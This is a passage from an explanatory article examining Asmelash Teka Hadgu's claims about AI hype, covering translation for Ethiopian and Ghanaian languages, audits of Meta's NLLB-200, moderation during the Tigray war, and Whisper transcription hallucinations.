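# Asmelash Teka Hadgu on AI hype, present harms and existential risk

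## Who Asmelash Teka Hadgu is and where he has stated his views

Asmelash Teka Hadgu is a computer scientist from Tigray, the northernmost region of Ethiopia, who builds translation and speech recognition software for languages of the Horn of Africa. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Lesan, a start-up that sells machine translation for Amharic and Tigrinya, and a part-time fellow of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). He also publicly criticizes AI hype, meaning public claims about an AI system that go beyond what its tests show. He says that large companies oversell general-purpose models (one model offered for many tasks or languages) and that people get hurt as a result.

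That complaint touches on a larger dispute in AI policy. Some people want to prioritize existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, while others want to prioritize the harm that AI systems already do. Hadgu's own statements concern systems that are in use or close to being used.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, founded and directs DAIR. Its researchers, based in Africa, Europe and North America, study the harm that AI and social media cause and try to build alternatives.

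Hadgu's interest in software for his own languages began with an undergraduate project in Tigray. He recalls in *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI* that the project aimed to translate Ubuntu, OpenOffice and Firefox into Amharic and Tigrinya, which free software licences allowed. According to his DAIR staff profile, *Asmelash Teka Hadgu*, he then took a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover, applying machine learning to scholarly communication, crisis communication and low-resource languages. Tesfaye (2020) reports in *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Is Making Web Content Available in Ethiopian Languages* that he met his co-founder, Adam Beaudoin, in Berlin at Entrepreneur First, a programme that matches people who want to start companies.

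### How a translation system learns

A machine translation system learns from parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. During training, the system receives a source sentence and predicts its translation one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the token in the human translation a little more probable. For a source sentence $x$ with human translation $y_1 \dots y_T$, training maximises $\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}, x)$, added up over every pair in the collection. Because nobody gives the system a grammar or a dictionary, a small or unbalanced collection produces a poor system.

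A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it. Amharic has about as many first-language speakers as Dutch, some 20 million, but Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train AI, contained almost 700 times as much Dutch, according to DW's *Bridging the AI language gap in Africa and beyond* (2023). The text that does exist also leans towards a few kinds of writing. Of the 4,000 sentence pairs in the test set for *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025), 1,500 came from religious sources, more than from news, health or schoolbooks. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) adds that scarce data is only part of the problem, and that political and economic oppression, too few trained people and poor digital infrastructure keep these languages short of resources.

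Untranslated Tigrinya is easier to find than Tigrinya with an English translation, and developers can use it to improve an English-to-Tigrinya system through back-translation. They run sentences that people wrote in Tigrinya through a Tigrinya-to-English system, then train on the resulting pairs, with the machine's English as the source and the human Tigrinya as the target. The English may be clumsy, but this does less harm than one might expect because the system is learning to produce the Tigrinya, which a person wrote.

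Developers then need a cheap way to score the output. The usual one is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a machine translation overlaps in wording with a human one:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the machine's output that also occur in the human translation, and $B$ is a factor that lowers the score when the output is too short. Suppose the human wrote "The school opened again on Monday" and the machine produced "The school reopened on Monday". Four of the machine's five words and two of its four word pairs match, but none of its three-word runs do, so the basic formula gives a good translation a score of zero. Such accidents partly even out over thousands of sentences, which is why researchers compute BLEU on whole test sets. BLEU still measures meaning only indirectly, through wording.

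In an early paper, *Evaluating Amharic Machine Translation*, Hadgu, Beaudoin and Aregawi (2020) built a test set of 2,912 sentence pairs from news, Wikipedia, Twitter and everyday conversation. Google Translate scored 23.2 from Amharic into English and 9.6 in the other direction; Yandex, the Russian search company, scored 4.8 and 1.3. They concluded that translation into Amharic was poor. This is probably right, but the two Google scores are not strictly comparable because Amharic often expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so a single wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong. Scores also depend on how the scoring software splits text into words. Changing this raised Google's score on Amharic Wikipedia sentences from 18.3 to 21.9 for the same translations.

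In the same paper, Hadgu and colleagues warned that a system can score well without translating well if its training data contain the test sentences, or if the training and test data both come from one narrow kind of text, such as scripture. Hadgu later accused large companies of training on test data.

### Lesan and its 2021 evaluation

Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin (2021) describe in *Lesan* how the company addressed the shortage of parallel text by digitising printed material. It made agreements with media companies, libraries and archives that held books and magazines in more than one language, and scanned the publications. Ordinary software for turning images of print into text handled the Ethiopic script badly or not at all, so the team wrote its own and corrected the errors in the output. They also added text from news, legal and religious websites, removed duplicates and split everything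 into sentences.

The team next had to match sentences with their translations. For each candidate pair, it used two existing translation models, one for each direction, to measure how predictable each sentence was given the other. A true translation should be fairly predictable both ways. This method is somewhat circular, because collecting data for a better translation model requires a passable one. The team then used the matched pairs to train a Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, which can draw on every other word in a sentence when processing each word. Finally, it used back-translation to add the untranslated text.

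Hadgu told DW in 2023 that Lesan relied mainly on students who loved their language, and that it paid them to gather material. Contributors picked trustworthy books and newspapers, digitised and translated them, and aligned the sentences with their translations.

To test the system, the team asked expert evaluators to choose 20 news stories, each a paragraph or two long, across subjects from politics to sport. The evaluators then scored the translations from 0 (completely wrong) to 4 (accurate and fluent), without knowing which system had produced which. The average scores for single sentences were:

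| Direction | Lesan | Google | Microsoft | Yandex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic to English | 2.68 | 2.58 | 2.13 | 0.23 |
| English to Amharic | 3.25 | 2.98 | 2.57 | 0.28 |
| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.94 | not scored | 1.92 | not scored |
| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.94 | not scored | 1.60 | not scored |
| English to Tigrinya | 2.33 | not scored | 2.32 | not scored |
| Tigrinya to English | 2.78 | not scored | 2.01 | not scored |

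Lesan came first in every row, and scores for whole stories gave the same order. From Tigrinya into English it led Microsoft by a large margin, 0.77 points on a five-step scale. From Amharic into Tigrinya and from English into Tigrinya it led by only 0.02 and 0.01, with standard deviations between 0.4 and 0.65, and on 20 stories those are ties. Hadgu and colleagues did not report the number of evaluators or a significance test. An average of 1.94 is just below the scoring guide's grade for translations needing minor changes, so neither system was good at translating between the two Ethiopian languages.

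The paper's abstract puts Lesan ahead of systems "such as Google Translate and Microsoft Translator across all six pairs". Google did not yet offer Tigrinya, so the evaluators scored it in only two of the six directions. The abstract's claim goes slightly beyond what was tested, which makes it mild hype by the definition given above.

Even so, in 2021 Lesan, a start-up with a few founders and paid students, at least matched two of the largest software companies in the world on these languages, and clearly beat Microsoft in some translation directions. The result covers only that year's products, so it doesn't show how Lesan compares with the systems of 2026.

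### Language tools and the Tigray war

War broke out in Tigray in November 2020 and lasted two years. Ali (2026), in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, puts the death toll at about 600,000. Calls for violence spread on Facebook and Twitter, and in 2021 militiamen murdered Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, after people on Facebook had called him a traitor and demanded his death.

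Gebru was still at Google when the war began. According to People of Color in Tech's *Social Media Is Encouraging A New “All-Out War” Between Ethiopia And Eritrea* (2025), she asked colleagues there to build language technology and basic moderation for languages such as Tigrinya, and was told that AI removes 95% of hate speech on Facebook. Google fired her a month later. At DAIR she resumed the project with Lesan, which helped create the tools, and Hadgu's fellowship is meant to develop that partnership. The open-source tools analyse social media in Tigrinya, Tigre and Amharic, which share a script.

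Gebru credits Hadgu's company with tools. Nuredin Ali, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Ali's co-authors drew the conclusions in DAIR's 2025 study of what it takes to moderate such posts well. The researchers collected 5.5 million posts about the war from Twitter (now X) by keyword. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* reports that seven experts fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English labelled 340 of them over four months. The experts were journalists, activists and a former content moderator, and they used a rulebook that the researchers had based on X's policies.

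The experts disagreed on 71% of posts at first, and on 40% after five rounds of discussion. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, adds that 51% of the labels a majority vote would have produced differed from those the experts reached through discussion. Majority voting is a common way for commercial moderators to settle disputes. Objections to it also came up in interviews with 15 moderators. One was that the larger ethnic group in the room wins whether or not it is right.

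The main finding is that moderators need to know more than the language. "Woyane" means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Elsewhere in Ethiopia, and in Eritrea, people may use it to mean either the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party, or Tigrayans in general. A platform may allow attacks on a party that it would forbid against an ethnic group, so a moderator has to know who is speaking and to whom. Ali found that platforms and their contractors hire for language skills and a superficial grasp of current affairs.

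The study was small, with seven people and 340 posts, and the fall in disagreement does not prove that the later labels were more accurate, since one confident expert can persuade the others. The initial level of disagreement matters more for claims about automated moderation. If well-informed native speakers differ on most of the hard posts, a claim that software removes 95% of hate speech depends heavily on who decided what counted. Lesan's tools could also have done only so much by themselves, because even good Tigrinya software would still have needed people to decide what such posts meant.

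### His public statements and his commercial interest

Hadgu has given interviews about Lesan, but three texts carry most of his criticism of the industry:

- "Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing" (2023), written with Gebru and Paul Azunre of the GhanaNLP group for PML4DC, a workshop on machine learning for developing countries. Its main target is Meta's publicity for NLLB-200, the company's 2022 translation model for 200 languages.
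- An opinion article in the July/August 2025 issue of Scientific American. In *A Chatbot Dystopian Nightmare* (2025), Hadgu and Gebru oppose replacing US federal workers with general-purpose AI. The online version has a longer title, *Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare*.
- A talk of his own, "Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI", on a panel about the digital divide at the UN's open science conference. The conference's concept note, the United Nations' *The Right to Participate in & Benefit from Science* (2025), gives the place and date as Tokyo, 16–18 October 2025. In the slides Hadgu accuses large technology companies of using the word "open" as marketing.

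He also sells a product that competes with those he criticises. Lesan is a for-profit company that earns its income from customers who might otherwise use Google, Microsoft or a free model from Meta. By 2020 it was charging for access to its translation software and for a document service, and had raised a first round of investment. It also makes large claims. In its application to a programme for social ventures (MIT Solve, *Lesan*), the company reported 90,000 users and 12 million translations, and set a goal of serving 100 million people within a year.

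None of this makes his criticism wrong, and he learned where the big companies' systems fail by building such systems himself. But his comparisons between Lesan and its rivals therefore need outside checks. He has made those checks easier than most vendors do by releasing the test data for both the 2020 and 2021 evaluations. Some of his dealings with Meta have been cooperative. Lesan went through a Facebook start-up programme in London, and the 2021 paper thanks Sergey Edunov of Facebook AI Research for comments on its design. Edunov was lead author of the back-translation study that Lesan followed.

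## The argument that exaggerated claims about translation cause harm

When Meta released NLLB-200 in July 2022, it announced that the model "supports 55 African languages with high-quality results". Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023), in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, replied that this was untrue of the African languages they checked, and that the announcement did damage. Their argument has four steps:

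1. Meta told the public that NLLB-200 translates 55 African languages well.
2. The project's data and model are too poor to support that claim.
3. The public, and the people who fund language technology, believe Meta anyway.
4. Local companies therefore lose support, and speakers get poor tools that Meta advertises as good ones.

Meta's announcement is vaguer than it sounds. The passages that Hadgu and colleagues quote set no threshold for "high-quality". Meta also reported gains of more than 70% over recent systems for some African and Indian languages, but a system can improve by 70% and still be bad. The quoted passages do not describe translation as solved, though Hadgu and colleagues say that Meta and Google "give the impression" of having nearly solved it. They object to Google's emphasis in a 2022 blog post, where the company celebrated translation for languages with no parallel text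 and conceded only near the end that the quality lagged far behind.

### The audit of Meta's data

Meta trained NLLB-200 on public parallel text, back-translated text and "mined" pairs. To mine pairs, software searches the web for sentences in different languages that seem to mean the same thing. Hadgu and colleagues examined the mined pairs for Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo, which has about 37 million native speakers.

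About 49% of the Amharic sentences, or 7,946,698, included the web address they came from. Eight websites supplied 1,577,139 of these, which is 19.84% of the sentences with an address and just under 10% of all the Amharic sentences. Hadgu and colleagues say none of the eight has any Amharic written by people, and infer that the sites translated their pages with software such as Google Translate. One of the eight is a marketing-technology site hosted in the United States.

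The share of machine-written Amharic could be higher than that, since the count covers only eight sites. It could also be lower in the text that NLLB-200 learned from. A copy of Meta's data notes on GitHub, under *No Language Left Behind*, describes a filtering step before training, and the audit did not establish how many of these sentences remained afterward. Hadgu and colleagues also object that many of the sites are hosted outside Ethiopia and Eritrea. This is weaker evidence, because international broadcasters and exiles publish good Amharic from abroad.

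Lesan also trains on machine-translated text, but how much harm such text does depends on which side of the sentence pair the machine wrote. In back-translation, the machine writes only the source sentence, so the system still learns to produce what a person wrote. An English-to-Amharic system trained on a scraped page of machine-translated Amharic learns to write like an older translation system, mistakes included. The same pair would do less harm in an Amharic-to-English system, provided a person wrote the English. Developers who back-translate also know which sentences are artificial and can give them less weight, whereas scraped pages are unlabelled. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which people publish machine translations they cannot check and AI developers then collect them as training data.

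Hadgu and colleagues also looked for sentences in the wrong language, using Lesan's own language-identification tool and checking a random sample by hand. They found 1.2% in the Amharic collection, 2% in the Tigrinya and 3.2% in the Afaan Oromo. These shares, which include sentences the tool could not identify, are too small to make a translation system bad by themselves.

### The audit of the test set

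Meta scored NLLB-200 mainly on FLORES-200, a test set it had built. Hadgu and colleagues found Amharic–English pairs in it that match Google Translate's output word for word, and printed five of them. They suspect that Meta's translators used Google Translate and then lightly edited the output, as translators working for African start-ups had done. If so, the test would favour systems whose output resembles Google Translate's. Hadgu and colleagues did not count the matches, and they say they cannot be certain.

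In their table, the Amharic is the source and the English matches Google's output, which is odd because FLORES began in English. Its makers took sentences from Wikinews and two related sites, and professionals translated them into the other languages, as Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Languages Still Left Behind*. So the English cannot have come from Google Translate. An exact match could still mean that the Amharic did, because literal machine output tends to translate back to the original wording. It could also mean that Google had trained on the test set, which is public.

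The complaint about the names in the test set is better founded. A random sample included Trafalgar Square, Harvard Law School and Arthur Guinness, but almost nothing from Ethiopia, Eritrea or Ghana. A system could score well on such sentences and still get the names of Ethiopian towns wrong. Taguchi and colleagues checked a later version of the set in four languages and also found it biased towards the English-speaking world. Their Asante Twi rater did not know how to translate "season" in the sporting sense.

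Their findings on accuracy are more mixed. The Twi rater judged 27 of 50 sentences correct and found no critical errors in the rest. One formula gives a quality score of 70%, well below the 90% that the makers of the test set claim, but another, which counts errors per word, gives 94%. The makers never explained their own formula in detail, so it is unclear which comparison is fair. Both scores also rest on one person's judgement of 50 sentences.

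### The Twi scores

Hadgu and colleagues tested the model itself only on Twi, a language of Ghana with about 9 million speakers. They compared it with Google Translate and with Khaya, a system from Azunre's own organisation, on everyday sentences and on news. NLLB-200 has two settings for Twi: "ak", meant for the Asante dialect, and "tw", meant for the Akuapem dialect. The BLEU scores were:

| System | English to Twi, colloquial | English to Twi, news | Twi to English, colloquial | Twi to English, news |
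|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.47 | 29.7 | 8.30 |
| Google | 15.6 | 8.62 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| NLLB-200, "ak" | 1.71 | 6.10 | 6.90 | 10.3 |
| NLLB-200, "tw" | 8.12 | 7.02 | 2.95 | 8.38 |

NLLB-200 does badly on colloquial text. Even in its better setting, it scores about half as high as the other two systems when translating into Twi and about a quarter as high when translating into English, so its results are hard to call high-quality.

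On the colloquial sentences, the Asante setting scores 1.71 for translation into Twi and the Akuapem setting scores 8.12, even though most of the sentences are in Asante Twi. Hadgu and colleagues do not explain this, but they point out that Meta confused the names. Its documentation calls one dialect "Akan" and the other "Twi", although both names apply to both dialects. Mixed-up training text could explain the scores, but so could a mistake in running the test.

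They describe their whole analysis as preliminary. They tested a small version of NLLB-200, with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because it is close in size to Google's compact translation models. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), Meta's paper on its newer translation models, uses a version of NLLB-200 five times as large for comparison. Larger versions usually translate better, so the table probably understates what NLLB-200 could do.

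Google's scores are a bigger difficulty for Hadgu and colleagues' claim that Big Tech's tools for these languages are "often provably inferior" to local ones. Google beats Khaya in three of the four columns, though two of those leads are too small to matter. In the third, news from Twi into English, Google scores 18.4 and Khaya 8.30, slightly below even NLLB-200's two settings. Khaya leads Google only on colloquial Twi into English, by 1.7 points, and the colloquial sentences come from a collection that Azunre helped to make. Khaya's score into English also drops from 29.7 on those sentences to 8.30 on news, a much steeper fall than Google's. A system trained on similar sentences would show this pattern, though the paper does not report what Khaya was trained on.

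The table therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. Meta oversold at least the small version of NLLB-200 for everyday Twi, but a large company's system matched or beat the local one.

### Whether the hype cost anyone money

Hadgu and colleagues state as fact in the paper's introduction that hype "siphons resources away" from organisations such as Lesan and Ghana NLP, but in the conclusion they call reduced investment "one potential outcome". They give no funding figures and name no investor who backed out.

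Benamara (2022), in *Meta Announces the Launch of NLLB-200, a Language AI Model*, repeated Meta's claim of "state-of-the-art results" to readers of the African technology press within days. This is some evidence that the public believed the claim, but little evidence of what investors believed. Hadgu himself has given other reasons why investors stay away. In *This company is building AI for African languages*, a news article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he names the small market, a lack of political support and poor internet infrastructure. All of these would hold back a start-up like Lesan even if Meta had never published anything.

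Interest in African languages also did not collapse after NLLB-200. In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) counted about 47 research papers on language technology for these languages in 2019 and more than 207 in 2023. They attribute the growth partly to community groups and dedicated funding programmes. According to *Lelapa brings AI talent back to Africa*, the South African company Lelapa raised $2.5 million, some of it from Google's head of AI. Microsoft reports on 26 selected African-language projects, with start-ups among the award winners.

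This does not refute Hadgu and colleagues either, because a start-up cannot pay its staff with research papers, and investment might have grown faster without Meta's publicity. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask investors why they turned translation companies down, or compare those companies' funding before and after July 2022 with that of similar firms in fields Meta had not entered.

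The harm to speakers is easier to believe, since low scores on everyday speech make bad translations likely. But the paper contains no example of a bad translation hurting someone, and a poor tool can be better than none for someone who knows it is poor. The advertising matters because people who expect good translations are less likely to check them.

Meta appears never to have responded publicly to the paper. Alastruey and colleagues still present NLLB as proof that high-quality translation can reach 200 languages. They also concede that current models often understand rarer languages but "struggle to produce them reliably".

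### The charges in the UN talk

In his UN talk, Hadgu accused large technology companies of breaking the rules of open science as well as using "open" as marketing. He said they had trained on data meant for evaluation, failed to credit the dataset HornMT, and built models on data they had no licence for. His slides list these accusations against "companies" directly after a slide about NLLB, and include no evidence for them.

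In 2022, Hadgu and two colleagues released HornMT, a free translation test set that covers Afaan Oromo, Amharic, Tigrinya, Somali and Afar. If a company trained a model on HornMT, HornMT would no longer be a valid test of that model, but the model's scores on other tests would still be valid. The slides do not show that any company did this, or which scores it reported.

The licensing charge is the easiest to check. Hadgu's example is JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts in some 300 languages. The copy of Meta's notes on GitHub confirms that Meta used JW300 for NLLB, and says that licensing problems had made it unavailable for translation training by the time of final publication. The notes don't specify what permission Meta had at the time it used the collection. Masakhane, a grassroots African research community, also relied on JW300 and dropped it over copyright, according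 to CIPIT's *AI for Good* case study.

Hadgu argues that these problems form a "vicious cycle". Large companies release overhyped "open" models whose results become the de facto standard. Local developers then have to release their own data, which the large companies reuse to strengthen their hold.

There is good evidence that Meta's work became a standard. Alastruey and colleagues call FLORES-200 the "de facto evaluation standard", which is almost Hadgu's phrase. UNESCO's public translation website runs on NLLB, according to the AI Alliance's *UNESCO Language Translator*. The cycle depends on local developers being forced to release their data, but the slides do not explain what forces them. Funders or academic custom might require it, but a company like Lesan could keep its data private.

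The cycle also leaves out what small teams gain from open releases. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* used data from Meta's NLLB project to adapt existing multilingual models to Tigrinya, and *MargEmbed-Akan* (2026) trained a Twi search tool partly on filtered translations from NLLB-200. Both projects improved tools for languages that Meta had served poorly.

### The Huniki federation

Hadgu's alternative is a federation of community firms called Huniki, which DAIR is incubating. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* page lists Lesan, Khaya, Ghana NLP, Lelapa and Algorine as well as DAIR. The members stay independent, but they can share data and approach large customers together. DAIR plans a single interface to all their tools, running on its own small data centre. This would address a commercial weakness of the separate firms. A customer who needs ten African languages can now buy them from Google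 in one contract, but would have to deal with several start-ups to get them elsewhere.

Members must also source their data ethically. Hadgu told the MacArthur Foundation, which has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023, that Lesan pays people from Tigray for their knowledge of dialects and has gathered colloquial speech that nobody could find online. Some evidence suggests that such care produces better systems. Ajao (2026), in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI*, reports that Yorùbá translation systems improve when their training text keeps the marks that show tone, which many public datasets strip out.

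The federation advertises that its models "Outperform the mega-models", a claim that needs the same scrutiny as Meta's slogans. The Twi scores support this claim against the small NLLB-200, but not against Google. The MacArthur Foundation likewise writes that Lesan's system "has been demonstrated to outperform" those of Google and Microsoft, without mentioning that the published comparison is from 2021.

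### Translation quality in 2025 and 2026

Meta's newer models, which Alastruey and colleagues presented in March 2026, cover more than 1,600 languages. Human raters compared them with the strongest competing open system in 57 translation directions, on a scale where 5 is perfect. Meta's models averaged 3.38 and the competing system 2.67. The gap was widest for translation from better-resourced languages into poorly resourced ones, at 2.99 against 1.61. Alastruey and colleagues say the overall gain moves many directions from "useless" to "useful", but only halfway to "really good". This claim is much more modest than the 2022 announcement. Their main results group languages by how much data is available, so they do not show how well the models handle Amharic, Tigrinya or Twi.

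They also re-examined the old model, NLLB-200. Using an automatic measure that they had calibrated against human ratings, they estimated that it translates Bible text into English well from about 130 languages. The test included only about 150 of the languages the model supports, so the result gives some support to what Meta said in 2022. But it covers only scripture and only translation into English, which is easier than translation out of English.

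*Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu, Azunre and colleagues, 2026), from Ghana NLP, is the broadest recent test of general-purpose models on Twi. It ran 19 models on Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages and averaged BLEU with chrF, a similar score that compares runs of letters as well as words. Twi averaged 21.82 across the models, fifth of the 43 languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, averaging 26.88 across all the languages. No model scored both highly and consistently, and Moore and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are not yet reliable enough for Ghanaian languages at scale. The test had no human raters, and some models may have seen the verses in training. It also left out Khaya, Google Translate and NLLB-200, so it does not show whether a specialised system would have done better.

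*MargEmbed-Akan* compared specialized and general-purpose models on search rather than translation. On questions written by Twi speakers, a search model adapted to African languages matched Google's general-purpose model and far outperformed OpenAI's. Recent general-purpose models did far worse on Twi than their English results suggest.

Models seem to handle Amharic better, at least when they only have to understand it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 could sort Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones. Translation into African languages was the hardest of the report's seven tasks. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) notes that most studies of Tigrinya translation had fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs to train on, and that systems often mistranslate or leave things out. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* adds that models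 may confuse Tigrinya with Amharic because the two share a script.

Good results in one of these languages are weak evidence of good results in the others. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, had people rate translations from English into two West African languages. Hausa scored between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, and Fongbe between 1.0 and 2.2. GPT-4o was the best model for Hausa, and Gemini was the best for Fongbe. The general-purpose models in these translation tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the strongest models could do by the end of 2026.

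## The argument against one AI model for every task

In 2025 Hadgu and Gebru extended the complaint about oversold general-purpose models to chatbots in government. Their Scientific American article opposes plans by the Trump administration and its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to replace, in one official's words, "the human workforce with machines". They argue as follows:

1. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes writes sentences that nobody said.
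2. This happens because one model both transcribes and predicts likely next words, and because OpenAI trained it on a mass of uncurated data.
3. Transcription is a much better-defined task than the work of federal employees.
4. Chatbots built on the same principles would therefore fail worse in government, where errors can endanger lives.

The article opens with an imaginary case in which a chatbot, asked about a missing Social Security payment, cancels all future ones. In a real recording transcribed by Whisper, a speaker said, "He, the boy, was going to, I'm not sure exactly, take the umbrella." Whisper added several sentences the speaker never said, including the claim that "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people". Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning fluent output that the input or the facts do not support.

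### How a recogniser comes to write words nobody said

Many older recognisers cut a recording into very short slices and choose a letter or a blank for each one. Silence produces blanks, which leaves little room for extra sentences. Whisper works more like a translation system. One part, the encoder, turns the sound into lists of numbers. Another part, the decoder, writes the transcript token by token, using both those numbers and the text it has already written. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

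$$p(y_t \mid a, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \cdot p(a \mid y_t, y_{<t})$$

Here $a$ is the audio, $y_t$ the next token and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. The first factor on the right is how likely the token is to follow the text, and the second is how well it fits the audio. Whisper does not compute them separately, but the equation shows what happens when a speaker pauses. The audio then fits most tokens about equally well, so the first factor mostly determines the next token. The decoder should then end the transcript, but if its training data paired silence with text, it may write a plausible sentence instead. Each invented word makes further invention more likely.

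OpenAI offers nearly the same explanation as Hadgu and Gebru, but only as a hypothesis. In the model card on Hugging Face's *Whisper* page, it suggests that the problem comes from noisy training data and from mixing next-word prediction with transcription. OpenAI also advises against using Whisper in high-risk settings such as decision-making, which supports the article's practical conclusion.

### How often Whisper does this

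Hadgu and Gebru don't say how often Whisper invents text, but Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured this in *Careless Whisper* (2024), the study behind the umbrella example. They ran 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds each, through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The clips came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because Whisper's inventions usually change from one run to the next, the researchers looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked them by hand. They confirmed inventions in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This method misses any invention that was the same in both transcripts.

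Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers classed as harmful. Examples include violence, made-up illnesses and false sign-offs such as "Thank you for watching". The researchers judged only the text and did not trace any injury to a real person.

The 1.4% includes every clip that failed in at least one run. The rate for a single run is 312 out of 26,280 transcripts, or about 1.2%. If clips fail independently at rate $r$, the chance of at least one invention in $n$ clips is

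$$1-(1-r)^n$$

An error that is rare in ten-second clips can be common in hour-long hearings. With $r = 0.012$, a ten-minute recording ($n = 60$) has a 52% chance of containing an invention, and an hour-long one ($n = 360$) has a 99% chance. In practice, failures cluster in certain recordings, such as those with long pauses, so fewer recordings are affected than the formula predicts.

Hadgu and Gebru do not mention that these rates were already out of date when the article appeared. In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips, and only 12 still produced invented text. Those 12 would give a rate of about 0.1%, or a 5% chance of at least one invention in a ten-minute recording. The true rate was probably higher, because a separate sample of 250 clips produced one new invention, but a single case is not enough to estimate how much higher.

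The study gives some support to the explanation based on pauses. Speakers with aphasia had inventions in 1.7% of their clips, compared with 1.2% for other speakers, and much more of their recording time contained no speech (41% compared with 15%). But within each group, clips with inventions had only slightly more silence than the rest.

### Whether generality is the cause

Whisper transcribes speech and translates it into English text. It is an odd example of "one model for everything" because it is general only in handling many languages and kinds of recording.

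Specialised systems also write token by token, including the Transformer that Hadgu and colleagues trained for Lesan, so this cannot distinguish them from general systems either. If generality is to blame, the problem must come from the training data or the range of tasks.

Some evidence supports the data explanation. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two recognisers trained largely on standard collections of transcribed speech. One predicts each token partly from earlier tokens. It transcribed 10,058 recordings, many of them distorted. A crude filter flagged 116 of the transcripts as suspicious, and an AI judge found fluent inventions in 8 of those. A sample of the unflagged transcripts suggests about 28 more, which would bring the total rate to roughly 0.4%. The other recogniser, which processes the audio slice by slice, had one confirmed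 invention among 185 flagged transcripts. Better data may explain these low rates, but both designs also tie their output closely to moments in the audio, and Whisper's does not.

Systems trained on carefully prepared data can do badly on other kinds of speech, a drawback the article leaves out. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compares nine recognisers by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. Wav2Vec2-large, a slice-by-slice system tuned on 960 hours of audiobooks, had an error rate of 1.79% on audiobooks but 32.15% on phone recordings of ordinary Americans. The smallest Whisper model tested, which is slightly smaller than Wav2Vec2-large, had rates of 3.50% and 11.51%. This comparison suggests that speech recognition has become more accurate overall outside the studio, whereas Hadgu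 and Gebru ask how it became less reliable than it used to be.

The same study is evidence against blaming the range of tasks. Five of the nine recognisers use general language models, pretrained on large amounts of text, as their decoders. If broad knowledge of language caused inventions, these five should have added the most words. On English spoken with an Indian accent, their rates of added words were all below 3.1%, while Whisper-large-v3's was 9.62%. Most of Whisper's additions were repetitions or small grammatical words, but about 9% changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Ginjala and colleagues think how a system handles sound matters more than the size of its language model. When they blanked out parts of the audio, a design that compresses sound heavily before passing it to a general language model got stuck in loops much as Whisper did.

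Whisper-medium, an older and smaller model, added only 1.53% on the same accented speech. A possible reason is that OpenAI trained large-v3 on 1 million hours of loosely labelled audio and 4 million hours that an earlier Whisper had transcribed. Any made-up text in those transcripts became training data, much as machine-translated web pages did for NLLB-200. Ginjala and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, it would support Hadgu and Gebru's complaint about uncurated data.

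Newer recognisers still write text for audio that contains no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, which did well on accented speech, did this for 25.2% of files that contained only noise. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%, on a test set its developers assembled. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), reports a rate of 86.88% for Whisper-large-v3 on non-speech clips. An earlier test with other sounds, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of 40.3% for the same model, so these rates depend heavily on the choice of sounds.

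Aparin and colleagues cut their figure to 27.33% by adjusting Whisper's internal signals as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no such loss. Whisper could still do the same range of tasks after both repairs, which is further evidence that this range is not the main cause.

### Amharic speech recognition

The case for specialised systems is stronger in Hadgu's own field. Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, had eight speakers record scripted customer-service calls in Amharic, then added the noise and distortion of Ethiopian phone lines. These are some of the word error rates, in percent:

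| Condition | Ethio-ASR-Amharic | OmniASR-LLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean studio speech | 40.5 | 31.59 |
| Distant microphone | 40.59 | 31.81 |
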